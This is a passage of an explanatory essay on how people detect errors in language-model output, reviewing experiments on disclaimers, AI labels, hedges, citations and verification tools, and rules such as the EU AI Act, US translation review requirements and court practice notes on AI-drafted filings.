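| Invented case | Look up the citation | Opponent or judge | Wasted time, a penalty, a weakened claim |
| Real case, wrong holding | Read the decision | Opponent or judge, if they read it | A ruling based on law that does not exist |
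| Needless concession | Know the law and the client's case | The client's own lawyer | A lost case |
| Missing medical warning | Know that the warning exists | Often nobody | Late or wrong treatment |
| Outdated or false news | Find a recent report | Rarely anyone | A false belief, serious before a vote or in an emergency |
| Wrong news source | Open the link and read it | Rarely anyone | Misplaced trust or blame |

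An opponent and a judge read a lawyer's filing, while usually only one person sees a medical or news answer. This may be why law has a public list of more than 2,000 cases of chatbot errors and the other two fields have nothing similar. The list's length partly reflects how well courts expose these errors, and is not evidence that chatbots are worse at law than at medicine.

Suppose a language model drafts a brief that cites 20 decisions. Looking up a citation takes a minute, and reading a decision properly takes half an hour, so the lawyer can rule out invented cases in 20 minutes but needs ten hours to rule out wrong holdings. If the model misdescribes one decision in 20, the lawyer will find one error on average in those ten hours. If a better model misdescribes one in 200, finding an error will take 100 hours on average. The better model makes a tenth as many mistakes, but it gives a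 lawyer with a deadline more reason to skip the reading, and a wrong holding that gets through does as much damage as before. A patient has a harder problem, because rereading a medical answer won't reveal a warning that it left out.

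## Which warnings, sources and checks help users

Few users will read the decision or guideline behind every answer, so developers add disclaimers, labels, hedges, links or buttons for checking to the answer itself. Many of these change how much people trust the text, but lower trust isn't always an improvement, because much of what current models write is true. These additions help people tell true answers from false ones only if they lower belief in the false ones more.

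### Caution is not discernment

Suppose people rate how strongly they believe a chatbot's answers, from 0 to 100. These invented figures show what two warnings might do.

| | True answers | False answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 80 | 70 | 10 |
| Warning A | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Warning B | 78 | 45 | 33 |

Warning A would look successful in a study that tested it only on false answers, but it doesn't make people better at telling true answers from false ones. If a chatbot gets 90 of 100 answers right and the warning makes users reject a fifth of both the correct and the incorrect answers, they avoid 2 errors but lose 18 correct answers. The warning is then worth using only if believing an error does more than nine times as much harm as losing a correct answer.

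Psychologists measure sensitivity (how well people separate true from false) separately from bias (how readily they accept claims, true or false). Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, did this with 196 students who took a hard quiz, most of them with a simulated chatbot that was wrong on 9 of the 30 questions. Students with a polite chatbot were more cautious than those with a neutral one and modestly better at spotting false answers. Politeness may not be the reason, because a chatbot had rewritten the answers to make them polite, and some came out strangely. One credits Hearst Castle to an invented Italian immigrant and ends by recommending "polite further inquiry". Such oddities might have made students suspicious.

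### Disclaimers

ChatGPT shows a standing notice that it can make mistakes. In an experiment published in 2026, 508 adults in Germany read a chatbot's answers about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Some first read a disclaimer that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and that its information might be poor. The disclaimer had no reliable effect on how trustworthy they found the chatbot or how credible they found its information. More than half of all participants failed a question about whether they had seen the disclaimer, but excluding them did not substantially change the result.

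The disclaimer may not have failed, because everything the chatbot wrote in that experiment was correct, and a good disclaimer should not change belief in a correct text. The experiment could not show whether the disclaimer would have lowered belief in a false text.

Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, tested both. They had GPT-3.5 answer general questions truthfully, with a subtle fabrication, and with an obvious one. For example, its answers to what colour the sun is when viewed from space were white, pale violet and neon green. The 419 participants each rated 18 answers for accuracy from 1 to 5, and about half saw a notice with every answer that it might contain inaccurate information.

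| Answer | Rating without warning | Rating with warning |
|---|---|---|
| True | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Subtle fabrication | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Obvious fabrication | 2.56 | 2.30 |

The warning only just passed the test. It lowered ratings of false answers by 0.16 and 0.26 points and did not affect ratings of true ones. Even with the warning, people on average rated the subtle fabrications slightly above the middle of the scale. They were also rating accuracy as they went, which people seldom do when they ask a chatbot their own questions.

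The same notice appeared with every answer, so readers couldn't use it to tell which answers were false. Any improvement had to come from readers thinking harder and drawing on what they knew. That can help them spot an absurd claim, such as a neon-green sun, but not a wrong year of birth that looks plausible.

### "Made with AI"

Unlike a warning about accuracy, a label that identifies a text as machine-written concerns its author. A common objection is that such labels make people distrust accurate text. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this a "transparency penalty" in *Beyond "Made with AI"*. They cite experiments by Altay and Gilardi in which AI labels lowered people's accuracy ratings of news headlines, even when the headlines were true or a person had written them.

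The German researchers also found that people trusted a chatbot less than a scientist who gave the same correct information (5.11 against 5.64 on a seven-point scale). In *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025), 4,927 Americans saw identical text presented as either AI or ordinary search results, and they trusted it less when they believed AI had produced it.

*LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, January 2026) found the opposite. In the study, 69 readers, nearly all with a good knowledge of language models, rated abstracts of machine-learning papers. Researchers had written some abstracts, a small Llama model had written others, and the model had edited the rest. Some readers were told who had written each abstract, while others had to guess. On a scale from −2 to 2, average trust in the human abstracts was 0.38 among readers who had to guess and 0.78 among those who were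 told. For the edited abstracts, the averages were 0.28 and 0.83.

Akpinar and colleagues conclude that disclosure also raised trust in abstracts written entirely by the model. Their figures barely support this, because trust averaged 0.51 among readers who had to guess and 0.54 among those who knew. Only the second average is statistically distinguishable from zero, but the two are almost the same. Clarity ratings did rise somewhat, from 0.81 to 1.04.

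The results may differ because of what people assume when they see no label. In the abstract study, readers who weren't told how the text was written suspected AI involvement in all three kinds of text and spent their effort looking for signs of it. Disclosure removed that suspicion and let readers attend to the research. Someone reading an unlabelled headline probably assumes that a journalist wrote it, so an AI label is an unwelcome surprise. If so, the penalty should shrink as people come to expect AI everywhere.

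None of this shows that a label helps anyone find errors. The study of abstracts did not include deliberately false ones, and a chatbot's true and false answers would get the same label. There may be good reasons to require labels, including legal ones, but most concern telling people that they are dealing with a machine.

### "I'm not sure, but"

A hedge can be more useful than a disclaimer because it can appear on only some answers, and the model often has some basis for choosing which ones. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured a model's confidence by the probability it gave to its own answer. They then showed people the model's explanation, without that number, and asked how likely the answer was to be right.

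They compared the two using AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose two right answers get 90 and 60, and two wrong ones get 70 and 50. The right answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

The models' confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.75 on multiple-choice questions (GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2) and 0.78 on trivia (GPT-4o). For people reading the explanations, the AUC was between 0.59 and 0.60. The models' probabilities therefore contained a good deal of information about which answers were wrong, but very little of it reached the reader.

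In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length and wording of the explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [B]". Someone who asks a chatbot to explain an answer may therefore feel more confident in it without being better able to judge whether it is right.

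The explanations also began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of the model's confidence. To estimate the effect of wording that reflected the model's confidence, the researchers kept only the ratings where the two happened to match. In these ratings, people's confidence was closer to the model's real accuracy and a better guide to its errors. This was a simulation, since nobody in the experiment used a model whose wording was reliable throughout.

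Even in the simulation, people did not answer more multiple-choice questions correctly, because they usually lacked the knowledge to improve on the model. When they rejected its answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time. A hedge can alert people to a doubtful answer without helping them find a better one. The quiz also required them to choose an answer, whereas a person at home could look the question up or leave it open.

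How confident an answer sounds strongly affects whether people rely on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% of those that began "I would answer it's", and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". Wording that doesn't match a model's accuracy can therefore do serious harm, and the usual training does little to encourage models to express doubt unprompted.

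In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested how people respond to hedged AI answers when they can also look things up. They asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the questions. For two groups, half of the AI's answers included a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems") or in an impersonal form ("There is uncertainty, but it seems"). The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. The table shows how often people answered correctly.

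| Hedge | AI right, no hedge | AI right, hedged | AI wrong, no hedge | AI wrong, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

Surprisingly, a random hedge helped more with wrong answers than it hurt with right ones, probably because it made people look further. In the first-person group, people reported using their own internet search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged answers. A search tends to confirm a right answer and correct a wrong one, even when a random hedge prompted it.

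Whether hedging helps users overall depends on how often the AI is wrong. By these figures, users do 3.0 percentage points worse with a first-person hedge when the AI is right and 8.4 points better when it is wrong, so hedging at random helps overall only if the AI is wrong on more than about 26% of questions. If the AI is right 95% of the time, users would do about 2.4 points worse. This is a rough estimate from an exploratory analysis, but it suggests that as models improve, their hedges need to match their actual uncertainty more closely.

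People still made many errors despite the hedges. When the AI was wrong, people who saw no AI answers were right 65% of the time, more often than people who saw hedged ones. People who saw first-person hedges were also less willing to use the system again, which gives a company a reason to omit the hedges.

Some systems mark doubtful passages in colour instead. *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) reports a search experiment in which colour-coded highlighting helped people notice errors and make better decisions. Li and Aral found that highlighting lowered trust, even when some of it was green to indicate high model confidence. The two findings are compatible because Li and Aral measured people's trust in a text and did not test whether they could find its mistakes.

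### A source shown and a source that supports

Suppose a chatbot writes that the town library is open on Sundays and links to the opening hours on the library's website. The link works, but the page lists only Monday to Saturday. A claim has evidential grounding only if the cited page supports it, and readers have to open the page to check.

Early AI search engines often failed this test. Stanford HAI's *Generative Search Engines* (2023) reported that half of their responses lacked supportive citations and that a quarter of their citations were irrelevant. Those systems are long out of date, but the distinction still matters because people respond to the presence of a link.

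Li and Aral gave some participants AI answers with links and others the same answers without them. The links raised trust and made people more willing to share the answer. The increase was the same whether the links were valid, broken or led to invented references. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, people who asked a chatbot questions trusted its answers more when they had citations, even if the researchers had chosen the citations at random. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less. Checking may have exposed the bad ones, but people who already had doubts may also have been more likely to check.

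Participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment clicked on a source link for only about a third of the answers, yet they reported relying on the linked sources for about two-thirds. One explained that if a link's title gave the same answer as the AI, "then I assumed it was the right answer". This partial check is not unreasonable, but it would not catch the library's missing Sunday.

Knor, Reiss and colleagues (2026), in *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, found that people were less likely to verify an answer when its sources were highly credible, and that prompts to verify did not make them check more often. Skipping the check saves time at little risk if the system represents its sources accurately, but if it misrepresents them, users are more likely to miss the error because they trust the newspaper or hospital cited.

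A link that nobody opens fails the standard of lowering belief in false answers more than in true ones, because it raises belief in both. Links are useful because they make answers easier to check. Li and Aral's participants clicked more and spent longer on answers that had links, so links provide some of this benefit in practice.

### Buttons and scores

A system can also offer to do the checking. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested this at Penn State University with 477 people who believed they were trying out a health assistant. The assistant gave them false information, including a claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy. Some participants saw a small warning icon, some had to click a verification button before continuing, some could choose whether to click one, and some had neither the icon nor the button. McVerry reports that trust fell only among those who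 clicked, and that nearly half clicked when they had the choice.

The icon's failure fits the other evidence on general warnings. The button did better because it gave people information about the particular claim. But all the answers were false, so the experiment doesn't show how the button would affect belief in true ones. Just over half of people didn't click it, even though they were testing a new product and had asked only one question. People who use a chatbot twenty times a day would probably click less often.

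Zhang and colleagues tested a panel beside the text that shows, without a click, how many of the text's claims have support, such as "5 / 5", and names some sources. They had 81 people each rate three short texts, on silk, matcha and quantum computing, from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). Some of the texts were fabricated, including one about a "Hua Dynasty" that never existed.

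| What readers saw | True texts | False texts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 5.78 | 6.28 | −0.50 |
| "Made with AI" label | 6.70 | 5.04 | 1.66 |
| Display of support | 8.08 | 3.93 | 4.15 |

The display produced a large difference, but the researchers had set it by hand to show full support for every true text and no support for any false one. The result shows that people will believe an indicator that is always right. The comparison with the label is weaker than it looks, because the topics were not evenly spread. For instance, all the unlabelled true texts were about quantum computing, and none of the labelled true texts were.

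A working product would have to calculate the display's value automatically. Zhang and colleagues' score for a text is

D = (1 − P) · tanh( (1/5) · Σ_c (Σ_s w)^1.2 )

A program splits the text into claims c and searches the web for sources s on each. The weight w of a source is its reputation (1 for a government site, 0.1 for Reddit) multiplied by the cube of its match, the share of the claim's key words that appear in the search result. The function tanh keeps the total below 1. To measure inconsistency, the model answers the same question five times, and P is the share of answer pairs that contradict each other. A text with five claims, each with one fully matching source of reputation 1, scores 0.76 if the five answers agree and 0.38 if half the pairs conflict.

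The researchers tested the score on 200 machine-written answers, 41 of which another model had judged false. The AUC was 0.535, close to the 0.5 that guessing would give. The web evidence alone did worse (0.47), and the consistency check alone did better (0.60). However, the consistency check can't catch an error that the model makes every time.

Zhang and colleagues explain that many web pages support popular misconceptions. Their formula is also flawed because w measures whether a page shares the claim's key words, not whether it supports the claim. A government page explaining that nobody can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon would count as strong support for the statement that people can, which is the same mistake readers make with links.

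A better checker would compare the claim with the source's content, and current models may do this much more reliably than a keyword match. Displaying the results with confidence is risky until tests show how often such a checker is wrong. Nobody in this experiment saw the panel report high support for a false text, but people who trusted the panel when it was right would probably have believed that report too.

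### Who does the checking

A disclaimer, a link and an optional button all leave the checking to the user. If 10,000 people read the same wrong health answer and each spends five minutes checking it, they will spend more than 800 hours in total finding the same error. More likely, most of them won't check. A company that corrects the answer before anyone sees it does the work once. It can't have people review every answer, because the model writes each one afresh, but it can run automatic checks and pay for the extra computation. Zhang and colleagues' method took 17 to 26 seconds per answer, which is too slow for a conversation but tolerable for a medical question.

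The remedies that are easiest for a company to adopt also help users least. A standing disclaimer takes one line and, in the German experiment, did not reliably reduce trust in the chatbot. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, first-person hedges did more to improve people's accuracy, but they also made people less willing to use the system.

In an experiment by Yazan (2026), people could search the web while using a chatbot but still relied on wrong answers. Those who consulted additional AI systems were more accurate, while those who used a traditional web search were not. The difference may only reflect that careful people are more likely to ask a second system. A second model can also repeat the first one's mistake, especially if it is a common misconception, so agreement between two models is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources.

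4TU.Ethics' *I know very well, but all the same…*, an essay from November 2026, argues that knowing how a chatbot works is necessary but doesn't protect people. The essay is about emotional attachment, where the difficulty is what users want rather than what they know. AI literacy, which many people hope will solve the problem, has a different limit with factual errors, because general knowledge about chatbots doesn't show which sentence is false. Knowing that models make things up therefore helps a user about as much as reading a disclaimer.

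The evidence on experienced users is mixed. Li and Aral found that people with degrees, technology jobs or frequent practice with AI trusted AI search results more than others did, but those with degrees or technology jobs were less swayed by links. Google's own explanation of how AI search works had no effect on trust on average, and it increased trust among people who had never used AI. The explanation mentions high-quality web results as a safeguard, which makes it partly an advertisement, so a neutral one might work better.

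The most useful lessons for users are probably narrow ones: that a link may not support the sentence beside it, that a longer explanation is no more likely to be right, and that it is worth spending five minutes checking a claim in the original source when a decision depends on it. Knowing the subject helps more than knowing the technology. A nurse who has never heard of tokens may notice a tenfold overdose that an engineer who builds language models might miss.

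## Rules for using language systems where exact meaning matters

Patients often can't spot a tenfold overdose in a machine-written answer that a nurse may notice, even if the answer includes a disclaimer or a link. Lawmakers, courts and health services have therefore put duties on the organisations that build and use language systems. Some rules require organisations to tell people that a machine wrote the text. Others require them to test the system and report its accuracy, or to have a qualified person review the output. A few prohibit using the system for a particular task.

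### High-risk uses under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, reserves its strictest duties on accuracy and oversight for "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product, such as a medical device, that needs an outside safety assessment under one of the EU laws listed in Annex I. It can also be high-risk because its intended use appears in Annex III, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as benefits and emergency triage, policing, migration and asylum, and the administration of justice and elections.

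Annex III includes software that helps a judge research the law, but not software that helps a lawyer write a brief. The chatbot that invented the Varghese decision would therefore not have been high-risk when the lawyer used it. A general-purpose program that a hospital uses to translate discharge instructions is normally outside both annexes too, since it neither sorts patients nor counts as a medical device.

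Even in a listed field, the Act exempts a system that poses no significant risk because it does only a narrow or preparatory task. One of the Act's recitals gives translating initial documents as an example. An asylum office could therefore argue that the software translating an applicant's papers is not high-risk, although a mistranslated date or place may make the applicant seem to be lying. According to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, providers who conclude that their system does only such tasks now also face lighter registration requirements.

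The Digital Omnibus, an amendment, made that change and also postponed the high-risk duties. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before many of those duties would have applied, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

| Duty | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
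| Put machine-readable marks on output, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk duties, Annex III uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties, Annex I products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Articles 13, 14 and 15 of the EU AI Act set duties for high-risk systems on instructions, human oversight and accuracy. As of December 2026, they do not yet bind anyone.

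### Telling people

Article 50 of the Act applies whether or not a system is high-risk. A provider must design a chatbot so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" (quoted in Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*). According to the European Commission, providers must also mark generated output so that software can detect it. An organisation that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard puts the maximum fine for most organisations at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

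Some American states have rules for AI in medicine. California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, applies when a clinic, hospital or doctor's office uses AI to generate messages about a patient's clinical information. Each message must include a notice that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human. The notice is not required if a licensed or certified health-care provider has read and reviewed the message. A Texas law in effect since January 2026 requires health-care providers to tell patients about the use of AI in their care, generally by the date of the first treatment.

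These disclosure rules correct only the false belief that a doctor or a journalist wrote the text. They do little to protect a patient from a wrong dose, because correct and incorrect messages carry the same notice, and the experiments on labels give no reason to think that readers catch the errors themselves. The contact details that California requires are more useful, since a person at the clinic can check the record, but the patient has to suspect an error before calling.

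The exemption for reviewed text sensibly gives clinics and publishers a reason to review, but California's law doesn't specify how thorough the review must be. A doctor can approve a draft after ten seconds and send it without the notice, and any error in it will look to the patient like the doctor's own advice.

### Testing accuracy and reporting it

Article 15 requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy for its purpose and maintain it throughout its life. Article 13 requires instructions that tell the deployer (the organisation using the system) what that level is, how the provider measured it, which foreseeable conditions could cause harm and, where relevant, how well the system works for particular groups of people. These duties matter for fluent systems because a buyer can't judge accuracy by reading samples that all sound competent.

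The Act sets no minimum score, and the score a provider reports depends heavily on the measure it chooses. Counting sentences with errors, for example, gives a far lower error rate than counting notes with errors. Article 13 at least requires the provider to report the measure along with the score.

A dispute in Texas shows what can happen without such a duty. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises hospital patients' records and drafts clinical notes. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company advertised a rate below 0.001% for hallucinations it called "critical" and below 1 in 100,000 for those it called "severe", although these two limits are equal. Texas attorney general Ken Paxton alleged that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived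 hospitals.

The Texas Attorney General's settlement with Pieces, a generative AI healthcare company, was announced on 18 September 2024, according to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024). Cozen O'Connor's *Generative AI Healthcare Company Settles with Texas AG over Product Safety* reports that Pieces must disclose known risks of error and explain what its measures mean and how it calculates them. The company can instead have an outside auditor substantiate its claims, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. Legal Newsline reports that Pieces must also make sure hospital staff know how far to rely on the product.

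The agreement did not establish the true error rate. Pieces denies any wrongdoing and stands by its figures. It told the health privacy publication HIPAA Journal that the agreement's "sole focus" was the accuracy of its hallucination rate. It also said that the terms last five years but the attorney general can end them after one. Healthcare Dive reports that the company said in a press release that the agreement was not a financial settlement.

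A rate that low is hard for anyone to verify. Suppose that an auditor checks n randomly chosen summaries and finds no severe error. If the true rate were 1 in 100,000, the chance of such a clean result would be

(1 − 0.00001)ⁿ

For the auditor to be 95% confident that the rate is lower, this chance must be no more than 5%, which requires n to be about 300,000. At one minute per summary, the check would take 5,000 hours, and the result would be valid only if the auditor recognised every severe error. Pieces had announced more than 5.4 million summaries, enough for such a test, but few hospitals could repeat it before signing a contract. Explaining the method is therefore the more useful half of the Texas terms. A hospital that knows how many summaries a company checked, and who checked them, can judge whether to trust the reported rate.

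A hospital can use testing to learn how often the software fails, and then choose a better product or decide where to put its reviewers. But even with full disclosure, test results can't show a doctor which of today's notes is wrong.

### What Article 14 requires of a reviewer

Review is the only one of these duties that deals with the individual output. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's online copy of the amended text, requires a high-risk system to let the people who oversee it understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. It must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article defines as the tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on the system's output.

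The EU AI Act is unusual among statutes in naming a psychological bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that automation bias is the only one the Act mentions and that the drafting history doesn't explain the choice. They also argue that the way the Act divides responsibility between provider and deployer doesn't match the causes of the bias. A provider can put a reminder on the screen, for instance, but the hospital using the system decides how many notes a doctor has to approve in an hour.

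Reminding people that they over-rely on machines also does little to help. In the film experiments, people who used the AI got most answers wrong even when they stood to lose money. A reminder gives them even less to go on than a financial penalty does, and neither identifies the doubtful sentence.

Regulators will have trouble telling good oversight from bad. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) observes that there is no clear standard for when oversight is "effective" or when an overseer understands a system well enough, and that such duties are particularly hard to test. The EU AI Act is more specific about some systems that identify people from their faces or bodies. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control. The Act has no comparable procedure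 for summaries or translations.

An organisation can test its reviewers by planting known errors in a sample of drafts and counting how many they catch. If a system makes a serious error in 10 of 100 notes and reviewers catch 7 of every 10 planted errors, about 3 notes in 100 will enter the record with a serious error. An organisation that records only that a human approved every note cannot tell whether the figure is 3 or 9.

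### A qualified translator for critical text

The United States has a more exact rule for health care. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination, including by national origin, in health programmes that receive federal money. Its regulations require reasonable steps to give people with limited English meaningful access. The National Health Law Program (2025), a legal advocacy group, explains that the regulations apply to virtually every organisation in the health system.

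One of those regulations, 45 CFR 92.201, deals with machine translation. In the text published as eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, a qualified human translator must review a machine translation in any of three situations:

- the text is critical to a person's rights, benefits or meaningful access
- accuracy is essential
- the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language

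The rule addresses translation errors that neither the doctor nor the patient can catch, because the doctor can read the English and the patient can read the translation, but neither can compare them. A translator can compare them, so this reviewer is better placed to catch errors than a doctor who approves a note from memory or a lawyer who skims a brief for its flow.

When the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adopted an earlier version of the rule, it justified it by warning that programs "may produce highly unreliable translations for certain languages", according to Slator, a translation industry news site. That version expected the translator to review the text for accuracy "and edit[] it as needed". The present rule requires only that the translator review it. A translator who checks only that the output reads smoothly, without comparing it with the English, would miss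 a dropped exception, and the rule does not require hospitals to measure how many errors their reviewers find. The case for the rule therefore depends on the reviewer's position, not on a demonstrated fall in errors.

The requirement still applies. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 regulations in Tennessee v. Kennedy, but only where they extended the definition of sex discrimination to include gender identity. The Federal Register notice (2026) confirms that the other provisions "remain in force", and HHS announced in June 2026 that it would keep enforcing the national-origin protections.

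In July 2026 HHS removed another protection by ending liability for unintentional discriminatory effects under Title VI, an older civil rights law that also covers language. LeadingAge, an association of care providers for older people, notes that the change applies only to Title VI, so it does not affect the translation rule. That does not ensure that hospitals comply with the rule. The health policy organisation KFF's *Overview of Health Coverage and Care for Individuals with Limited English Proficiency* (2026) suggests that the Trump administration's designation of English as the official language may reduce the supply of language services.

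The review requirement is harder to apply to live speech. Lawyers writing for Mondaq read it as covering interpretation as well as translation, but nobody can review a spoken sentence before the patient hears it. A separate provision of the regulation covers speech and requires the hospital to offer a qualified interpreter. A hospital that offers only a speech translation app would struggle to show that it had met this requirement.

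### Drafts in the clinic and signatures in court

NHS England, which runs the health service in England, issued guidance on AI scribes in April 2025. Clinicians must check a scribe's output, and correct it where necessary, before they act on it or put it in the record. The organisation that deploys the scribe must also assess its clinical risks and its handling of personal data. A product that summarises a consultation, rather than just transcribing it, is likely to count as a medical device and need registration with the UK's medicines regulator.

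Giving duties to both the clinician and the organisation is a good idea, because a clinician can easily approve an omission by accident. Before buying a product, the organisation can check whether it tends to leave out what patients mention about their mental health, an omission that a tired doctor may not notice at the end of a clinic.

American courts mostly rely on a duty that predates language models. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal claims are supported by existing law or a serious argument for changing it. LoDuca signed under that rule without reading the cases. After the affair became public in 2023, Judge Brantley Starr in Texas began requiring lawyers to certify either that no part of a filing was drafted by generative AI or that a person had checked any AI-drafted text against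 a traditional legal source. The Fifth Circuit proposed a similar certificate but decided against it in June 2024, reminding lawyers that existing rules already required accuracy.

The Fifth Circuit had a point, because a lawyer who ignores the duties that come with signing a brief may also ignore a certificate. A certificate can still help someone like Schwartz, who thought ChatGPT was a search engine, because he would learn at the right moment that it can invent cases. It wouldn't have helped much with the corrected brief in Leiske v. Kidd, where a certificate that every cited case existed would have been true.

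The Supreme Court of New South Wales, in Australia, has a more demanding rule. Under its practice note, in effect since February 2025, the author of written submissions must verify that each authority cited exists, is accurate and is relevant, and can't rely only on another generative AI tool to do so. Verifying relevance means reading the decision, which can reveal errors that looking up the citation would miss. Reading also takes far longer, and the court can't easily tell whether a lawyer has done it.

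### When to leave the system out

The same Australian practice note forbids using generative AI for the content of affidavits and witness statements. An affidavit has value because it records what a particular person saw or knows. A model could write a clear, plausible and even true affidavit that is more definite than the witness's memory, and a witness who reads the polished version may come to accept it. Checking the text against a law library wouldn't reveal the change. A ban makes sense here because the witness can nearly always speak or write without the machine.

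In *ChatGP-why*, Emily Bender (2023), one of the linguists behind the parrot and octopus arguments, sets out a more general test for using synthetic text. Under this test, a use is acceptable only if the content doesn't matter or people can check it thoroughly and efficiently. The text's fluency must also not mislead, someone must be able to filter out biased or hateful content, and the task must not call for originality. She lists possible uses, including practice conversations for language learners, game characters, help with short emails, and finding a forgotten word. For safe use, she adds that developers should test the software for the exact task and keep the version stable, and that a person or organisation should be accountable for the content.

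A medical answer for the general public fails this test, because the people asking can't check it efficiently. Translation is a less clear case. Bender lists it among the things language models are good for, and a translator can check a page in less time than it takes to write one, but a patient without a translator can't check it.

Bender also argues that a system for finding information is "arguably more dangerous at 95% accurate than 70%", presumably because people stop checking. Whether this is true depends on how many errors users catch. Per 100 answers, the weaker system makes 30 errors and the better one makes 5. If users catch 90% of the weaker system's errors, 3 get through, so the better system does more harm only if its users miss more than 3 of its 5, which could easily happen. But if users miss even 20% of the weaker system's errors, 6 get through, more than the better system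 makes in total.

Her claim is therefore most plausible for users who can check answers but lose the habit, and least plausible for those who never could, such as a patient who can't read English. A more accurate translation is safer for that patient, unless the hospital responds by dismissing its interpreters or using the software for riskier documents.

One argument against restriction is that many people already lack adequate help. KFF estimates that about 28.5 million people in the United States have limited English. In its 2023 survey, half of adults with limited English had met at least one language barrier in health care in the previous three years. Thirty per cent had trouble understanding a provider's instructions, and 27% had trouble filling a prescription or understanding how to use it. Those barriers existed despite laws that entitle patients to free help. People with no lawyer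 or doctor to consult are in a similar position, and they would still have none if a rule took the chatbot away.

Speakers of less common languages fare worst. In 2022, KFF found that 39 states offered a translated application form for Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, but only 13 of them offered one in any language besides Spanish. Among people with limited English, 77% speak Spanish, Chinese, Vietnamese, Tagalog or Arabic, and the remaining 6.5 million or so speak other languages.

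This argument is strong against a ban that offers no replacement for the system, but weaker as a defence of unreviewed output. A hospital that hasn't looked for an interpreter can always say the alternative is "nothing", and cheap software gives it less reason to look.

### Discharge instructions in Dzongkha

Suppose that on a Friday evening, a hospital in Ohio is about to send home a woman who reads only Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan. Her instructions in English are "Take one warfarin tablet every evening. Do not take ibuprofen. Come back at once if your stools turn black." Warfarin prevents blood clots, and taking ibuprofen with it can cause dangerous bleeding. A nurse can have a language model translate the instructions in seconds.

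Nobody present can check whether the Dzongkha translation is accurate. Translating it back into English may hide a mistake, and a second model may be unreliable because Dzongkha is so rare in training text. The patient can tell whether the translation reads naturally, but a fluent mistranslation would also read naturally.

The possible harm is severe. If the translation drops "not" from the second sentence, the sheet will contain an instruction to take the drug that could make her bleed. If it drops the third sentence, she may wait at home while bleeding. With either mistake, the instructions would still be clear and well formed.

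A qualified translator could find either mistake in a few minutes, and American law requires that review here because the text is critical and accuracy is essential. But a Dzongkha translator is hard to find on a Friday evening. The rule makes no exception for languages with few translators, so it causes the longest delays for the languages in which machine translation most needs checking. The EU's AI Act would probably not require a hospital in Lyon to have the same sheet reviewed, even after the high-risk rules begin to apply, though other laws on patient care might.

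The decision then depends on the alternative. These invented figures show how many of 100 such patients might seriously misunderstand their instructions.

| What the patient gets | Patients who seriously misunderstand |
|---|---|
| English sheet only | 30 |
| Machine translation, unreviewed | 10 |
| Interpreter by video, patient repeats the instructions back | 3 |
| Machine translation, reviewed | 2 |

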